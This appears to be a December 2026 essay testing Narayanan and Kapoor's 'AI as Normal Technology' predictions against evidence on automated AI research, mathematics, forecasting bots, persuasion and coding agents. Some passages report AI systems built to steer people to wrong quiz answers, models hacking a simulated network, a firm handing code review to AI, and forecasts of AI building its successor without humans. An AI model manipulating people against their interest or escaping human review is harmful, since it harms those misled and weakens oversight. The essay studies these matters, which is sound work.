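In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark agree that people still have better research judgement than AI, but they think this matters less than it seems. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this work. So research would speed up even if AI never learned to choose problems well, because each researcher could direct far more research work. This argument is the best reply to the August case studies, since it holds even if their findings are right.

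Favaro and Clark also have some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. They collected 129 moments when Anthropic's researchers had made a poor choice, and asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and that of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

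As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain was somewhat lower.

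But research had sped up much less than coding. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gap like this because of Amdahl's law, which they cite in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their August essay on the case studies. Under this law, the parts of the work that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get, just as they limit a programmer's gain from faster coding.

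If AI does half of the research a hundred times faster, the research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If AI does 90% of it at that speed, the whole goes about nine times as fast, and at 99%, about fifty times. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong reason to expect modest gains while people still do much of the work, but a weak one if the share AI can do keeps rising, as Claude's share of the code did at Anthropic.

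Google DeepMind's evidence is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the laboratory attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment.

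Claude has improved fastest at research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Favaro and Clark warn against expecting the same speedup in real training runs, because the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The result fits Narayanan's view that AI does best where a computer can check the answer.

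Another Anthropic experiment, published in April 2026, is closer to the August case studies. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

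The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is the part of research that Opus 4.8 did badly in the shadow evaluations. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a score to improve. Their result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

The shadow evaluations had no such number, because the task was to produce a paper that experts would find worth publishing. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to run these evaluations regularly, and results from stronger models should show whether their judgement is catching up with their engineering.

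Some people who know the technology well, but also have a stake in it, expect AI research to be fully automated soon. In May, Anthropic co-founder Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was an over 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI.

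### Mathematics as a test of creativity

In his July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which a scientist connects apparently unrelated problems. He allowed a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He suggested that people, unlike current AI, can improve their mental picture of a problem as they work on it, so they can sleep on it and do better the next day. He called these ideas hypotheses that needed testing.

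Mathematics soon provided a test. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. So AI was not mostly finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through enough cases.

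Narayanan's distinction between checkable and uncheckable tasks still holds up quite well. Mathematicians can check a proof, and increasingly a computer can too, so by his theory AI should do well at mathematics. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven, which is a superb record in mathematics even though it would be a terrible one in accounting.

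However, he seems wrong to treat creativity as the typical uncheckable task. A task can require creativity and still have an answer that a computer can check. Mathematicians had assumed that the hardest of these problems would need new ideas, and AI has solved some of them. One could reply that real creativity lies in choosing the problem, which people still mostly did, but that is a much smaller claim than the one in the keynote.

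Choosing research problems may be becoming the scarce skill. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warned that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. He said even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. This fits Narayanan's prediction that people will spend more of their time deciding where research should go.

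AI research is probably harder to automate than mathematics but easier than most science. Some of its goals are measurable, such as reducing prediction error or running cost. But testing an idea at full scale can require an expensive training run, and no program can verify that a new method was worth finding.

### Which limits would survive

Even a fully automated laboratory would have limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, highlights the time it takes one generation of AI to produce the next. If that is always six months, ten generations take five years, however much better each one is. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of them would fit into a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months never exceeds twelve. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards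 zero. Training runs and experiments need processors and electricity, so in practice that time has to stop shrinking at some point. It could still shrink enough to produce systems vastly better than today's.

Narayanan lists four barriers outside the laboratory that he says no laboratory will solve: unreliability, the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems, knowledge that nobody has written down, and regulation. That claim seems too strong, because better AI could weaken some of these barriers a great deal.

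| Limit | Could automated AI research weaken it? |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | Yes, because it is a property of the model |
| Fitting AI into existing systems | Largely, because much of the work is programming, but the firm must grant access |
| Unwritten knowledge | Partly, if AI learns from fewer examples, but people must let it watch and ask |
| Proof of safety | A little, through better simulations, but regulators may still want real cases |
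| Laws and licences | Only if people decide to change them |
| Reorganising a firm | Only partly, because managers and staff must still agree to it |
| Learning what a drug does over decades | Hardly at all |

Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, which has as much reason as any company to expect AI to improve itself, accept several of these limits. They write that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. They think bottlenecks would still determine how fast life changed for most people, even if only the speed of its computers limited the laboratory's work. The two sides therefore agree that some limits would remain, but disagree more about how much of the economy depends on them.

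Reorganisation is the hardest stage to judge, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take the longest. Automated research wouldn't make an insurance company's departments agree on a new way of working. But a new insurer could start with AI agents and a small staff, with no old departments to reorganise. Favaro and Clark believe that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If so, part of the economy could change as new firms replace old ones. The new insurer would still need a licence, capital and customers willing to trust it, and self-improving AI wouldn't automatically supply those.

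## What the authors said would count against them, and what happened

Some readers of "AI as Normal Technology" have asked what could refute it. Slow diffusion fits the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect sectors to move at different speeds, so fast diffusion in a few of them fits too. They also compare AI to electricity and the industrial revolution, so very large effects fit as well. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this kind of argument from history, taken to its limit, would rule out any change bigger than those people have already seen.

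The authors partly invited the complaint by saying in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they were stating a worldview, not defending a proposition. But they also wrote that they had "tried to make predictions" that would show whether AI was behaving like normal technology. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation in Asterisk magazine the same month, Narayanan said that a claim such as "the outside world limits how fast AI develops" is too broad for a yes-or-no question on a forecasting site. He suggested that people instead list what each worldview predicts, gather data, and judge which one fits better.

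That is a sensible way to compare worldviews, but it gives the judge a lot of freedom, so the exact wording of each prediction matters. The clearest test is the one in the joint statement, where the authors accepted that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed. Nobody can apply that test yet. These statements can already be compared with events:

| Statement | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
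|---|---|---|
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting (April 2025) | AI has caught up with a team of professionals and won an open contest | Held so far |
| Nor at persuading people to act against their own interest (April 2025) | AI beat untrained people in an experiment with small stakes | Undecided |
| AI will leave people far behind, as in chess, at relatively few real tasks (April 2025) | Mathematics may be becoming one of them | Undecided |
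| A growing share of work will consist of controlling AI (April 2025) | True of programmers, though one company gave much of the checking to AI | Held so far in software |
| A general assistant that works out of the box in 2025–26 would be "a big shift" (April 2025) | Agents are still inconsistent; coding agents come closest | Undecided |
| The world of 2027 will look much like 2025 (September 2025) | National statistics have changed little | Undecided, but on course |
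| A leaderboard will warn when agents cross capability thresholds (September 2025) | Narayanan now thinks capability isn't what holds back AI's economic potential | Reworded |
| AI's impact on real software engineering "appears to be modest" (April 2025) | Programmers took up coding agents within months | Reworded |
| Diffusion takes decades (April 2025) | Narayanan now says this of adaptation | Reworded |

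None of these has clearly failed. But several could hardly have failed within twenty months, and three survive in a different form.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They thought that chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, and that skilled people are already close to that limit. They admitted that the prediction was imprecise, because they didn't know how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

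At the time, people were well ahead. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions as teams. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

*score = 100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)*

If something happened that the bots had thought 60% likely and the professionals 66% likely, the bots score about −9.5. Zero is a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six tournaments:

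| Tournament | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically assigned the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, which is a tie. But Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so one team could still be noticeably better.

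The tournaments also cover much more than geopolitics. In spring 2026 the two teams answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from petrol prices to elections. The bots beat the professionals on questions with a numerical answer and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small. Questions about elections and wars are mostly of the types on which the bots lost, so the overall result may slightly overstate the bots' skill at geopolitics.

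The Metaculus Cup is closer to what the authors had in mind. Each season, people and bots compete on about fifty questions, such as whether the United States will attack Iran, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). In the spring, people took the first two places and a bot came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

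The September result doesn't refute the prediction, because the Cup ranks individual entrants and the prediction is mainly about teams. Luck also matters a lot when many entrants of similar skill answer only fifty questions. In August, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had compared such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, the company whose bot came third in the spring. In Wilson's summer comparison, people still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier.

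A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. AI had caught up in May on questions generated from data series, where it helps to look up numbers and past frequencies. By July one system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable every year.

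Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* argues that if an AI relies on market prices, its forecasts will move whenever the market does, while good forecasters can ignore dramatic news. In its work for clients, the company hasn't found AI equal to its superforecasters. It admits that the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

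So the prediction has held, but only because AI has matched people and not clearly beaten them. If chance sets a limit that people have almost reached, the bots' scores should now settle near zero. The last two scores fit that, but they would also fit if the bots were about to overtake people. De Neufville thinks the bots can still improve, because they can't yet read some web pages that people can. In September The Economist asked whether forecasting has limits that neither people nor AI can pass, in an article that Jutarnji list reprinted in Croatian as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026).

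Even a tie between AI and superforecasters matters in practice. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI can answer quickly and cheaply. He thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. It is still unclear how well this carries over to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

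If the bots do become better forecasters than people, the authors could still claim that their prediction held, because their September 2025 guide counted AI tools as part of human ability. *AI is not normal technology* complains that any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. The complaint is fair, but the prediction can still be tested under the wider definition by checking whether a person working with an AI forecasts better than the AI alone. The original essay accepts that in chess the person "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". If the same became true of forecasting elections and wars, the prediction would have failed under either definition.

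### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They stressed self-interest because in many persuasion experiments, participants give up little or nothing by being persuaded. In one they criticise, an AI tried to get people to accept a claim or to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

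Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People earned money for correct answers on a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders also had a financial incentive to succeed. Claude was more persuasive in both directions, and the people it steered towards wrong answers earned less.

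That counts somewhat against the prediction, particularly because much better models have appeared since. But the human persuaders were not trained, and little money was at stake. The quiz-takers also thought they were getting help, so they didn't know they were acting against their own interest. A proper test would compare an AI with professional salespeople or experienced fraudsters, and participants would risk a loss that mattered to them. Few ethics committees would approve that, so the prediction may stay undecided for a long time.

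The reasoning behind the persuasion prediction is also weaker than for forecasting. Chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, but it isn't obvious what would similarly limit persuasion. The authors mention limited patience as a minor human weakness, but it is a major constraint on fraudsters. An AI no more persuasive than a good con artist could hold thousands of conversations at once without getting tired, so fraud could become much worse even if the prediction is correct.

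Forecasting and persuasion were examples of a broader claim, that there are "relatively few" real mental tasks at which AI can "blow past" people as it does in chess. *AI is not normal technology* offers two counterexamples, predicting the shapes of proteins and proving theorems. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make the second counterexample much stronger than it was when that essay appeared. But "relatively few" has no number attached, so several more exceptions could appear before anyone could call the claim false.

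### What Narayanan told Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, expected faster change than Narayanan did. She repeatedly asked him what would change his mind, and his answers were more specific than anything in the essay.

She asked Narayanan about a fairly general personal assistant that would arrive in 2025 or 2026, work out of the box, send emails, book flights, and be good enough that he would want to use it. He said it "would definitely be a big shift". He had about half a dozen barriers in mind, including reliability, cost and prompt injection (hidden text that tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions). If developers overcame them all in a year or two, "even for one application", it would significantly change his evaluation.

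With less than a month of 2026 left, the assistant Narayanan described probably hasn't arrived. He and his colleagues tested models released up to the middle of the year, and the agents still often failed when repeating a task they had already solved. But it isn't clear what he would accept. In his July keynote, he said that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working automatically, and doing high-stakes work. If booking a flight is low-stakes, that rule allows almost exactly the assistant that would have been a big shift in 2025.

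Coding agents are the best candidate for the "one application". About a year after the conversation, AI was writing most of the code at some companies. Narayanan could answer that people still supervise the work, so the reliability barrier remains. That is a good answer for most firms, but a weaker one for the company where AI took over much of the code review. His overall estimate did not change. In April 2025 he expected AI to transform the economy "gradually over decades", and in July 2026 he still spoke of decades.

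He also told Cotra that the most convincing experiments would develop a real-world ability purely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. Hacking may be the nearest case so far. OpenAI's models broke into a simulated, hardened company network without human help, but this didn't show that they could break into a real company's network with staff defending it.

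Cotra also said that if she could look inside AI companies, she might see them rapidly letting AI act as a team leader, make purchasing decisions and move large amounts of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reports show AI writing most of the code while people still direct a lot of the work, which is some way short of what Cotra described. But outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish. Narayanan supported rules that would make them disclose more. Without such rules, this condition could be met and he might not know.

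He said that if the security balance shifted towards attackers as models improved, that would suggest a level of capability at which people should consider slowing down. He saw no sign of such a shift in April 2025. He wanted regular contests between automated attackers and automated defenders, like one that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had held about a decade earlier. The British hacking tests of 2026 had no active defenders, so they measure only the attacking side of the contest he wanted.

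Most of these conditions are about what AI can do, which seems to conflict with the authors' later rule that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their thesis. The two are compatible if one distinguishes a better model from a finished product that has already overcome the barriers of cost, security and reliability. Narayanan also told Cotra that the gap between capability and reliability would most likely take a long time to close, but that this was "not logically required".

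### The world of 2027 and the warning system

So far, the evidence supports the guide's statement that the world of 2027 will look much like 2025. AI assists a small share of American work hours, productivity growth is ordinary and unemployment is low. But the authors never said how different the world would have to look for the statement to be false. Someone who works in mathematics or network security might already say that the world doesn't look much like 2025.

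It also does little to separate the two camps, because *AI 2027*'s main authors have agreed that even early 2029 will look basically like the present if nobody has built strong AGI by then. But if AI beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters think it may, and shops, offices and hospitals still looked the same, Narayanan and Kapoor would have passed a much harder test than they have so far.

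The plan for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard could have been the authors' best answer to the charge that nothing can refute their theory. By warning that agents had become capable enough to transform a field, they would have committed in advance to a point at which their theory could be tested.

They have since built useful parts of such a system, including the reliability tests and the evaluations of long tasks. Their August 2026 study of AI research came closest to the original idea, because it had a pass-or-fail standard, a paper good enough for a conference to accept, and both agents clearly failed to meet it.

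But in his July keynote Narayanan said that AI's economic potential already exists and "is not gated by capability", which makes such a warning much less relevant. If he is right, models have already crossed the important thresholds, and how quickly firms reorganise is now direct evidence about the barriers outside AI.

But in the same talk he listed unreliability as one of the barriers, so slow adoption could still be due to either the agents or the institutions. A warning system could have distinguished these two causes, which is a good reason to finish it.

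### From "modest" to "particularly rapidly adopted"

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's impact on real software engineering was "hard to measure but appears to be modest". In July 2026, Narayanan called software engineering a good leading indicator because coding agents had been "particularly rapidly adopted".

The first statement described conditions at the time, and it was probably right. METR's trial from early 2025 found that AI made experienced developers slower. The authors predicted neither that the impact would stay modest nor that it would change rapidly. Their general account of adoption emphasised how long people take to change their habits, and programmers were a large exception.

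Another of the essay's claims about software has held up less well. It said that better models had not removed the need for "manual coding" of the ordinary parts of a product, such as the screens that users see. *AI is not normal technology* argues that this is already false because some companies now write very little code by hand. That seems right about typing the code. People still have to decide what the product should do and make sure it works, but the essay had used the manual coding itself as evidence that building applications would stay laborious.

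The authors' later account of the profession has a clearer basis in the 2025 text. "AI as Normal Technology" predicted that "an increasing percentage of human jobs and tasks" would involve controlling AI, and that specifying what AI should do would become a bigger part of work. This is close to what happened to programmers. The authors expected market forces to drive the change, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. The company that gave much of its code review to AI is a partial counterexample, since it loosened human control without an obvious loss of quality.

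The authors would have to admit that their June 2026 claim that AI "won't" replace software engineers was mistaken if the number of engineers fell sharply while demand for software kept growing. They couldn't easily treat software as a special case, because they had called it a leading indicator.

The speed of adoption never put the authors at similar risk, and it could not have been evidence for them, because their thesis could accommodate either fast or slow adoption. If programmers had ignored coding agents, the authors could have cited that as a good example of slow diffusion. Programmers adopted them quickly, and the authors cite the field as evidence that jobs survive even rapid adoption. That argument is reasonable, and the employment figures mostly support it, so the survival of the jobs is evidence for the authors.

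### Which stage is the slow one

The April 2025 essay said that for earlier general-purpose technologies, "diffusion occurs over decades, not years", and expected the same of AI. It attributed the delay to both individuals and institutions. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan treats early adoption and adaptation as separate stages and applies "takes decades" only to adaptation. He adds that adaptation has not really started, even in software.

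His idea predates 2026. "AI as Normal Technology" had already said that the diffusion of a disruptive technology might require new structures for firms and new laws and norms, and its main example, the electrification of factories, is about reorganisation. The September 2025 guide also contrasted the steady change in users' behaviour with institutions that may not reform at all. So the authors had started to separate the two stages before the most awkward evidence, Claude Opus 4.5 and the surge in coding agents, arrived two months later.

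Still, the change makes the forecast harder to disprove. An entire profession adopting AI within a year would have counted against the authors under the 2025 wording, but under the 2026 wording it is only early adoption. Narayanan would have had much less need to insist on the difference if programmers had been slow to change their habits.

The newer claim is also harder to check, because it is unclear when adaptation begins. A critic could reasonably say it began when one company handed code review over to AI, in which case adaptation is already under way and moving quickly.

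Narayanan is now more specific about the end date than "decades". He expects people to have "fundamentally reorganized work" a couple of decades from now, which means around 2046. This makes his forecast easier to test, though it would be easier still if he named something he expects firms not to have managed by 2030, such as running a large software company with a tenth of its present staff.
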